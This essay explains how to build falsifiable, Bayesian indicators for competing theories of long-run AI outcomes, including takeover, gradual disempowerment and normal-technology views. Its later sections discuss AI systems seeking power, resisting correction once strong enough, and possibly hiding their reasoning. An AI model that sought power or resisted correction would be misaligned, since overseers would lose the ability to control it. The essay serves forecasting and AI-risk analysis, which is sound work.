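# Designing falsifiable indicators for theories of long-run AI outcomes

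## What the theories claim and what an indicator is

Theories of long-run AI outcomes predict what artificial intelligence will do to human societies over the coming decades. Some theorists expect AI systems to seize power, some expect people to lose influence gradually, some expect a lasting balance among many AI powers, and some expect AI to spread through the economy roughly as electricity did. Governments and companies have to choose policies long before anyone can see who is right, so forecasters and AI researchers have begun to look for indicators. An indicator is something people can observe in the next few years that should make one theory more believable and another less.

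### Four theories

In a takeover, AI systems seize control from humans, usually in a relatively short time. This is the conventional picture of an AI catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of newer and slower scenarios, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith among the proponents of the takeover picture. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold a strong form of it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI.

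Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any seizure of power, because these systems' dependence on human labour and thought is largely what keeps them serving people.

In a stable multipolar outcome, several AI developers, states or AI systems hold power, none dominates, and the arrangement lasts. Unlike the other three theories, this one has no founding text. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, comes closest to mapping it. It sorts futures by the speed of progress and by whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control advanced AI. Having many actors does not guarantee stability. In one of CFG's decentralised endings, a research group strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, and a wave of automated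 hacking follows before a wary equilibrium sets in.

The view of AI as normal technology is that AI will change society over decades, as electricity or the internet did. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which extends their 2025 essay of the same name, Kapoor and Narayanan base the economic half of the case on slow diffusion. Firms have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects jobs.

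### What each theory is made of

Each of these theories combines several claims. For example, Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the takeover worry into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a rough probability. The first, about capability, is that developers will find it possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion). These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would bring about. Later claims concern motive (some of these systems seek power), scale (their power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity) and value (that disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential). Carlsmith put the probability that all six claims hold at about 5%, and called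 the estimate highly unstable.

The probability of a whole chain like this is small even when each step looks likely. Six steps that each have a 60% chance, given the steps before, have a combined probability of a little under 5%. (These are not Carlsmith's figures.) Evidence about one step also changes the combined probability. If it raised a single step from 60% to 90%, the combined probability would rise to 7%.

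The links differ in how soon anyone can examine them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) labels Carlsmith's premises with terms such as timelines, situational awareness (a system's knowledge that it is an AI, and of whether it is in training or in use) and power-seeking. Experimenters can look for situational awareness in current systems. They can also look for power-seeking, but only in weaker systems than those the argument is about. Nobody can observe permanent disempowerment before it happens.

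Kulveit and colleagues also build their case from six numbered claims. The other two theories are stated more loosely, but they too combine claims about capability, motive, institutions and timing.

| Theory | Capability | Motive | Institutions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | Some AI systems seek power for their own ends | Human defences fail to contain them | Often years or decades, then a fast end |
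| Gradual disempowerment | AI competes with people in almost every role; no sudden jump needed | AI systems need no plan; competition pushes firms and states to replace people | Economy, culture and state drift once they need people less | Incremental, with no fixed date |
| Stable multipolar world | Rivals stay close behind the leader | No power gambles on dominance | Deterrence, defences or agreements hold | The balance outlasts the arrival of very capable AI |
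| AI as normal technology | Capabilities may advance fast | People keep control of AI, even without a full solution to alignment | Adoption stays slow | Decades |

Claims in the capability column are the quickest to check, because developers and outside testers measure capabilities continually. Evidence about institutions arrives more slowly, in employment figures, laws and surveys. Claims about motive are the hardest to check, because a future system may behave differently from its weaker predecessors. Claims about timing can be checked as the years pass, but only if the theorist gave dates.

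Even so, a claim that people can check soon may not distinguish between the theories. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan and several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues set out with specific dates, AI that speeds up AI research soon leads to superhuman systems. Members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term points on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised not to find any. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be much surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

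Economic statistics have the same weakness so far. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about the labour market, citing average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%. But the *AI 2027* authors also expect AI to behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. This term means systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply. Ordinary growth figures before that point therefore fit both views about equally well.

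The two camps disagree about strong AGI. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it, while Kapoor and Narayanan accept that its development and deployment within a decade would mean their view had failed. That condition could be hard to test, because in a guide to their position on the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they also doubt that people would necessarily know, even afterwards, whether anyone had built AGI.

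### Falsifiability, and forecasts that give a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea to a contrast he saw in his youth between Einstein's theory and Freud's psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which the older physics made very improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted it. Psychoanalysis, as Popper saw it, could be made to fit any human behaviour. Critics now bring a similar charge against theories of AI doom. Popper thought unfalsifiable ideas could still have value, but he insisted that anyone testing a theory agree beforehand on which observations would refute it.

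Whether a claim can be refuted depends largely on its wording. "AI will one day disempower humanity" has no deadline, so the event would confirm it, but no number of years without the event could refute it. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. One clear counterexample would refute this prediction, once people agree on what "meaningfully" means, but no number of years without one would prove it. Adding "by 2100" to the first claim would make it refutable too, although the refutation would come too late to help today's policymakers.

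A forecast stated as a probability is hard to falsify. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Neither survival nor extinction would contradict the forecast, because it allowed for both. Popper recognised this difficulty in simpler cases, such as coin tossing, where no finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the statement that heads has a probability of one half. Scientists handle this by convention, treating extremely improbable results as if the theory had forbidden them. But the convention needs many trials, and this forecast has only one.

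The forecast can still gain or lose support, because a belief about 2100 constrains beliefs about nearer events. Say the same forecaster sees an even chance that AI systems do most AI research by 2035, and puts extinction at 35% if they do and at 5% if they do not. (The numbers are invented.) The parts have to add up to the whole:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%

If humans still do most of the research in 2035, the forecaster's own figures imply that the estimate should fall from 20% to 5%, other things being equal. If AI systems have taken over the work, it should rise to 35%. Neither result refutes the original estimate, but a forecaster who refuses to revise it has abandoned the reasoning behind it.

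Popper thought that predictions in natural science are mostly conditional, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". He distrusted unconditional prophecies about history. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and modern society is neither. He also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. This argument applies strongly to AI, where so much depends on research that nobody has done yet. It is a stronger objection to confident timelines than to conditional forecasts, which describe what would follow from a discovery without predicting that the discovery will come.

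Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists rarely give up a major theory over one failed prediction. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's laws to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune there. Had they found nothing, Lakatos argued, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an intervening belt of asteroids before Newton's laws. People with a theory of AI's future have at least as many excuses available, and some will be good ones. One missed indicator should therefore usually lower confidence in a theory without refuting it. How far confidence should fall depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation was under each of two rival theories.

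### Indicators and the rules that settle them

An indicator is an observable quantity or event whose value should change how probable we think a theory is. A leading indicator is one that people can observe well before the outcome it bears on. Armed robots in the streets would indicate a takeover, but too late to be a leading indicator. The "AI R&D progress multiplier" in *AI 2027* is a better candidate. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier climbs well before superhuman systems appear, so outsiders who could measure it would have some warning.

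An indicator often has to be read alongside a second one. For example, a gap of a few months between the leading AI developer and its rivals supports the multipolar theory only while research runs at roughly its usual speed. Kapoor and Narayanan think that hostile states can match the most advanced capabilities within months, but *AI 2027* also places the leader's competitors only three to nine months behind, so a short gap alone doesn't distinguish the two views. If AI tripled the leader's rate of algorithmic progress while its rivals had no comparable help, the leader would make eighteen months' worth of ordinary progress in six months.

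Operationalization means rewriting a vague claim as a question with a date, a threshold and a source that settles it. The resolution criteria are the written rules for declaring that question true or false. They serve much the same purpose as the criteria of refutation that Popper wanted in place before a test. The source matters because, as Popper also saw, every test has to stop at some statement of fact that people agree to accept. He compared this to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach under agreed rules and which can still be mistaken. When two forecasters name a statistical series in advance, they agree to let its figures settle the question, even though those figures could be wrong.

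### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

The claim "humans will lose control of the economy" is so vague that we can't tell whether two people expect the same future by asking whether they believe it. To make the claim checkable, a question-writer needs something that people already measure and that would probably change if the claim came true.

Labour's share of national income is one option. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of US GDP that goes to pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and they cite a series from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. A question could then read:

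> Will labour's share of US GDP in 2035 be below 50%, according to the first figure for that year in the Groningen–Davis series?

The 50% threshold is a judgement, chosen because it is far enough below the historical level that a yes would need an explanation. An ordinary fluctuation might trigger a threshold of 58%, and a threshold of 10% would be reached only after the change was obvious to everyone, too late to give early warning.

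The resolution criteria have to cover problems with the data. Statisticians revise their figures, so the question specifies the first one they publish. They also publish late and might discontinue the series, so the rules need a deadline (say, the end of 2038) and a substitute source. Leaving these points open invites a dispute in 2036, when the people involved will already know which answer they want.

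Translating the theory into this question loses much of it, most importantly control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay rich through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income while labour's share of income tends towards zero and they have less and less say in economic decisions. The question would resolve to yes in that case. It would also resolve to yes if human shareholders took a larger share of income and kept control of the economy, but that is a problem of inequality among people and belongs to a different theory. The question could also resolve to no after control had moved to AI systems. Firms might keep paying people about as much as before while AI systems chose the investments, suppliers and new hires, so labour's share would hold up.

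The question also covers only one country, while the original sentence was about humanity. Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss, but a share that had fallen by 2035 could recover by 2040. A recession, a change in accounting methods or a shift in trade might lower the share even if AI had little effect. The question also leaves out culture and the state, which are as important to their argument as the economy.

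Consumer spending is a second indicator that captures some of what labour's share misses. It makes up around 70% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and reflects what people want from the economy more directly than wages do. If labour's share fell below 50% while consumer spending stayed near 70%, households would still be directing most of the demand, with money from sources other than work. If both fell, the sceptic's position would be harder to defend. Neither indicator measures what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich on paper. For that, the question-writer would have to track whether ordinary households can still afford food, land and energy.

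## How to measure whether an observation tells theories apart

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that an observation should make to a belief. Take two rival theories, A and B, and an observation E. P(A) is the probability that someone gave theory A beforehand, and P(E|A) is the probability of seeing E if A is true. The probability of A after seeing E is then

P(A|E) = P(E|A) × P(A) / P(E)

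The same formula holds for B. The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the observation, because it averages over every theory that might be true, including theories nobody has thought of. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B cancels it and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The new odds are the likelihood ratio times the old odds. If both theories gave the observation the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how striking the event is. Most benchmark results barely change the odds between *AI 2027* and Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, because both predict much the same results.

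An expected event can still help tell theories apart if it doesn't happen. Suppose one theory gives a benchmark result a 98% chance and its rival gives it 90%. Seeing the result favors the first theory by a ratio of only 1.09, while not seeing it favors the rival by 10% to 2%, or 5 to 1.

With more than two theories, an observation may separate some pairs and not others. Suppose labour's share of US GDP has a 40% chance of falling below 50% by 2035 under gradual disempowerment, 40% in the run-up to a takeover, and 10% if AI is a normal technology. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.) The fall would favour gradual disempowerment over normal technology by 4 to 1 but leave the odds between gradual disempowerment and takeover unchanged.

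### A worked example

A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of a distant outcome. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. Her crux is whether an AI system causes a large, well-documented disaster by 2035, which she thinks is 20% likely. She would raise her probability of catastrophe to 30% if that disaster happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, which is her current forecast.

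The likelihood ratio is easier to understand with 1,000 imagined futures. An early disaster happens in 200 of them, and 60 of those end in catastrophe. Of the other 800, 40 end in catastrophe. So the disaster happens in 60 of the 100 catastrophic futures (60%) and 140 of the 900 others (15.6%). The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, or about 3.9. If the disaster doesn't happen, the ratio is 40% / 84.4%, or about 0.47.

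The odds form gives her own forecasts. Multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3.9 gives 3 to 7, or 30%, and multiplying them by 0.47 gives 1 to 19, or 5%.

### How much a crux is worth

The likelihood ratio describes the effect of an answer once it is known. Someone deciding which questions to ask also has to consider how likely each answer is. Value of information (VOI) does this by averaging over the possible answers.

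One version uses variance, which for a yes-or-no event of probability p is p × (1 − p). The forecaster starts with a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A yes would change it to 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and a no would change it to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.08. The crux reduces the variance by 0.01 on average, or about 11%.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report on drawing forecasting questions out of AI experts, use a version based on information theory. They compare the forecast after each answer with the forecast before it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is

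D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Writing U for the ultimate question (the distant outcome) and c for the crux, the value of information is the expected divergence:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

The VOI equals the improvement the forecaster can expect in her log score, a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a yes in the example has a divergence of 0.222 bits and a no has a divergence of 0.024 bits. Weighting these by the probabilities of yes and no gives a VOI of 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or about 0.064 bits.

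A figure of 0.064 bits means little by itself, and it also depends on how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who puts extinction at one in a million. By his own lights he has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises it to 0.1%, so every crux looks nearly worthless to him in bits. They therefore divide by the most that anyone with that starting forecast could learn, which is the value of being told the outcome itself. This maximum is the entropy of U:

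H(U) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Percentage of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI / H(U)

At p = 0.10 the entropy is 0.469 bits, so the crux in the example scores about 14% of the maximum. This percentage is the same for any logarithm base.

The percentage is the share of uncertainty that the crux should remove on average, but a single answer can increase uncertainty. If the disaster happens, the forecaster moves from 10% to 30%. She has learned something important, but her uncertainty, measured as entropy, has risen from 0.469 to 0.881 bits. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates the divergence for a yes answer with the fall in entropy, but the two are equal only after averaging over both answers.

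Averaging gives a dramatic crux a low score if it is unlikely to occur. For example, the same forecaster might think of an event with a probability of 0.001 that would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 90%.

| | Disaster by 2035 | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe forecast if it happens | 30% | 90% |
| Catastrophe forecast if it doesn't | 5% | 9.9% |
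| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 3.9 | 81 |
| Likelihood ratio if it doesn't | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Variance removed | 11% | 0.7% |
| Entropy removed | 14% | 0.5% |

The dramatic event has a likelihood ratio about twenty times as large, but she will almost certainly never see it, and she would learn almost nothing from not seeing it. McCaslin and colleagues noticed in their interviews that experts seem drawn to events like this when asked for indicators. Such events may still be worth watching for if watching takes little effort. VOI in this sense measures expected learning and leaves out what anyone would do with the knowledge, so a government might reasonably keep a plan for an event that scores 0.5%.

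The measure also gives a high score to a crux that overlaps with the outcome. Learning whether AI causes human extinction by 2095, for example, would remove most of the uncertainty about extinction by 2100, but it would be useless as a warning. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), Molly, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends banning such cruxes.

Inconsistent forecasts can also inflate the score. Molly describes an expert who first says 10%, then answers questions about a crux in a way that implies 13%. She treats the inconsistency as useful information, because thinking about the crux changed the expert's mind. That seems right for helping people think, but it is risky for ranking questions. If the expert started at 10% and now gives 13% whichever way the crux turns out, the question still scores about 1.4% of the maximum, even though its answer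 makes no difference to the expert's forecast. McCaslin and colleagues avoided the worst of this by asking people to revise forecasts that no consistent set of probabilities could satisfy. For example, a crux with a 20% chance can't raise a 10% forecast above 50%, since the yes branch alone would then contribute more than 10%.

VOI describes one person's uncertainty, but people who disagree may want to know whether resolving a crux would bring them closer together. *Conditional Trees* defines a value of discrimination for this, which is two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. The paper measures disagreement by how much each person would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. If two people differ only about whether the crux will happen, and would agree with each other given either answer, learning the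 answer should remove all of their disagreement.

But a crux can be informative to both people without reducing their expected disagreement. A sceptic might also give the 2035 disaster a 20% chance, but have forecasts of catastrophe that are all a tenth of the first forecaster's: 1% now, 3% after a disaster and 0.5% without one. Both would learn from whether the disaster happens, yet by this measure their expected disagreement grows by about 5%.

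### What quiet years show

A warning shot is a visible, limited harm or near-miss that reveals a larger danger. Suppose theory A expects one with a probability of 20% in any year, theory B expects one with a probability of 5%, and five years pass without any. If the chance is the same every year and the years are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of B is

(0.95)⁵ / (0.80)⁵ = 0.774 / 0.328 ≈ 2.4

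Someone who began with even odds should now give A a probability of about 30%. The change is modest because each quiet year favours B by only 1.19 to 1, so it would take fourteen to pass 10 to 1. One warning shot favours A by 4 to 1, enough to cancel about eight quiet years.

If both theories expect a warning shot with a 5% chance a year, both give five quiet years a probability of 0.774. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and it would still be 1 after fifty quiet years. A sceptic who cites the lack of disasters so far therefore has to show that the theory they reject made disasters likely by now. Some versions of the takeover theory predict no warning, so quiet years count slightly in their favour.

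One can calculate in advance how much evidence a year of watching will provide on average. McKeigue's *Quantifying performance of a diagnostic test as the expected information for discrimination* recommends this kind of measure for medical tests. It averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the results expected if one of the hypotheses is true. For the warning shots, a year provides about 0.20 bits if A is true and 0.14 bits if B is true, where one bit doubles the odds. A decade of watching would typically move the odds towards the true theory by a factor of about 4 if that theory is A and 2.6 if it is B. Unlike VOI, this measure doesn't depend on how probable anyone thought the theories were at the start, so a believer and a sceptic can agree on it if they agree on what each theory predicts.

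The calculation also assumes that people notice every warning shot. If companies hide half of them, or half go unrecognised, the visible rates fall to 10% and 2.5% a year, and five quiet years favour B by only about 1.5 to 1. The calculation assumes a constant rate too. A theorist may expect trouble only after AI systems do most AI research, in which case quiet years before then are not evidence against the theory. This is a fair reply if the theorist said so in advance.

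### Indicators that move together

It is tempting to combine several indicators by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This works only if, under each theory, knowing one indicator doesn't help to predict the next. The general rule for two observations is

[P(E₁|A) / P(E₁|B)] × [P(E₂|A, E₁) / P(E₂|B, E₁)]

The second ratio asks how probable E₂ was under each theory given that E₁ had already happened.

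Suppose the AI disaster occurs, raising the forecaster's forecast from 10% to 30%, and the government soon passes an emergency AI law. She had judged that such a law, taken alone, also had a likelihood ratio of 3.9. If she multiplies the two ratios, her forecast rises to 62%. But if any government would pass such a law after a disaster, whether or not a catastrophe was on the way, the law adds no evidence and she should stay at 30%. In an intermediate case, a law follows the disaster in 90% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 60% of the others. The law's likelihood ratio after a disaster is then 1.5, and her forecast should be about 39%.

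Some correlation between indicators is harmless. Two good indicators of the same theory tend to occur together because the theory makes both likely. Double counting comes from a link that remains even after we assume a particular theory, such as a common cause or one event leading to the other. Many AI indicators are linked in this way. For example, revenue pays for chips, chips allow larger models, and larger models score better on benchmarks. A list of ten such indicators may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

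To detect these links, McCaslin and colleagues asked a small group of skilled forecasters to consider four cruxes together. For each of the sixteen combinations of yes and no answers, the forecasters estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. This is laborious, and each added crux doubles the work. Whether two questions overlap may also vary from person to person. Molly points out that two questions can be redundant for someone who sees both as signs of "institutional competence", but separate for someone who thinks governments handle each kind of crisis differently.

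### Scoring evidence against competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts faced much the same problem long before AI forecasters did, and one of their methods, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), avoids most of the mathematics. Richards Heuer of the CIA described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His chapter on ACH starts from the observation that analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation and then look for evidence that fits it. They usually find plenty, and fail to notice that most of it fits the other explanations too.

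An analyst can list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and delete the rows that are consistent with all of them. Heuer compares such rows to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but gives little idea of which illness it is. He calls evidence's ability to tell hypotheses apart "diagnosticity", which is the likelihood ratio without numbers. In his made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statements had no diagnostic value because he might say anything in either case, but more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents had some.

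The analyst then counts the minuses in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, and the pluses matter far less. The analyst next checks how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items of evidence, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and lists future events that would show things taking a different course. Heuer also wants analysts to record missing evidence and ask whether nothing happened, someone is concealing it, or nobody looked.

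Counting only the negative scores is hard to justify. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence, scored from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Counting only negative scores ranks B first, because its negative total is smaller. This ranking can be badly wrong. If each of the first four items is twice as probable under A as under B, and the last is a third as probable, then the evidence, if independent, favours A by 16 / 3, or more than 5 to 1. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the method comes from a misreading of Popper, whose argument concerned universal claims such as "all swans are white", not claims about a particular country's plans.

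Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches in a 2000 paper and found that it had a significant advantage (cited in Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Later experiments have mostly contradicted this finding.

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to train in ACH and use it, or to work however they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common twelve features were in each tribe. Their probabilities missed the correct ones by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Random guessing would have missed by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. Both groups' probabilities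 for the four tribes added up to far more than 100% (177% with ACH and 154% without).

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reasoned. Only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the others. These shares are the prior odds in Bayes' rule, and the ACH table has no place for them. If the features are treated as independent, including the shares makes the Conda the most likely tribe, at 46%, while leaving them out puts the rare Acanda slightly ahead. About a third of each group picked the right tribe (36% with ACH and 33% without).

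Analysts who used the method did rate the usefulness of each feature much more accurately. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. So the table seems to help people recognise diagnostic evidence, which is most of what someone choosing indicators needs, but it doesn't seem to help them turn that evidence into probabilities.

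The tribes task was tidier than a real investigation. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel tried to get closer to one by giving 227 members of the public vaguely worded evidence from informants of varying reliability. ACH again did not make people's judgments more consistent, and its users gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis. Karvetski and Mandel also report that, in an earlier experiment, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

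A more mathematical procedure can have the same problems. In that earlier experiment, described in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), a method that broke Bayes' rule into steps also failed to improve accuracy or handle correlated evidence. Training in Bayesian reasoning has done better on consistency. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that 43 analysts gave more coherent probabilities immediately after a brief lesson.

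The largest gains came from correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to sum to 100% and then averaged all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61%. Some of this drop is unimpressive, since averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the four tribes, which it could not do for random numbers.

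For theories of AI, a sensible compromise is to keep the table but replace the pluses and minuses with probabilities. Heuer himself suggested that analysts ask, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Someone filling in the table this way has to commit to a number for every theory, including the ones they reject, and can then see which observations are nearly equally probable under every theory. Without this step, people produce many indicators that do little to tell theories apart. In the tribes experiment, the 18 ACH analysts who listed future indicators came up with 68 in total, and Dhami and colleagues judged that 27 of these could have counted either for or against the analyst's conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

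## How a theory of AI's future becomes untestable, and how to repair it

A table of probabilities helps only if the people who hold each theory fill in their own column before the events and stand by it afterwards. Believers and sceptics both have ways to avoid doing this. Some are legitimate, which makes the illegitimate ones harder to spot.

### Blaming an assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem in 1906. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

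Bayes' rule can divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumption used to test it. Suppose theory T is that current training methods give AI systems motives nobody intended, and assumption A is that such motives would show up in tests of today's models. Someone gives T a probability of 50% and A a probability of 60%, and treats them as independent. If both are true, a large round of tests is certain to find unintended motives. Otherwise, there is a 20% chance that testers report some anyway. (These figures are invented, like the others below that have no named source.) If the tests find nothing, the probability of T falls to 29% and that of A to 43%. If the person had started out 95% sure of A, the probability of T would have fallen to just under 5%.

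A bad result counts less against a theory if its holders had little confidence in the assumption before the test, so afterward they may be tempted to remember trusting it less than they did. They can guard against this by writing down their confidence in the assumption before the test.

Lakatos proposed a way to judge the changes people make to their assumptions after a prediction fails. He called a change progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to predict Neptune, later attributed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were respectable when he made them, because each gave other astronomers a place to look.

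### Predicting nothing before the decisive moment

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* made this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which it treats as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that builds tools for automating work, so they have a commercial interest in AI development continuing. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

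Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about earlier systems, without requiring evidence of a hostile superintelligence. If it predicts nothing about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They found almost no experimental research in the book's main chapter on misalignment, which relies on an imaginary dialogue between aliens and stories about a fictional AI company. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

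The word "functionally" matters because the claim in the book's title is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be false if a company built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived alongside it. But if the claim were true, nobody would be alive to record the confirmation.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the test is missing because humanity gets only one critical try. An AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction until some point, after which it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work afterward. On this view, making weak systems behave well doesn't test the theory's main claim.

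Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp gap between AIs that people can switch off and AIs that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, yet can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can observe problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which will kill their keepers once they mature, however slowly they grow.

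Yudkowsky himself suggested that a good test for disputes like this is to ask whether we should expect to see the evidence if the theory is right. In *Demands for particular proof appendices* (2010), he considers a creationist who complains that nobody has a video of apes evolving into humans. If we had a camera that could film the past, the lack of a video would be strong evidence against evolution. Since we have no such camera, the video would be missing whether or not evolution is true, so its absence isn't evidence either way.

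People rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and Barnett and colleagues count this against the theory. By Yudkowsky's test, this is weak evidence. S.K. points out in a line-by-line rebuttal of the essay that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. But under the same test, the theory still has to make some predictions about today's systems. If present training methods produce strange motives, some sign of them should appear in models too weak to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently agree, since they cite such signs.

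Supporters of the single-try argument could repair it by saying how large a jump in capability would count as the gap, and by forecasting whether safety methods that work on one generation of models will still work on the next. Each time the methods still work after a large jump, confidence in a sharp gap should fall a little. S.K. replies with the story in *AI 2027*, where a company improves its models step by step and still ends up with a dangerous one, partly because researchers can't read its predecessor's reasoning. A fictional example can't show that this is likely, but it suggests tracking whether researchers can still read advanced models' reasoning.

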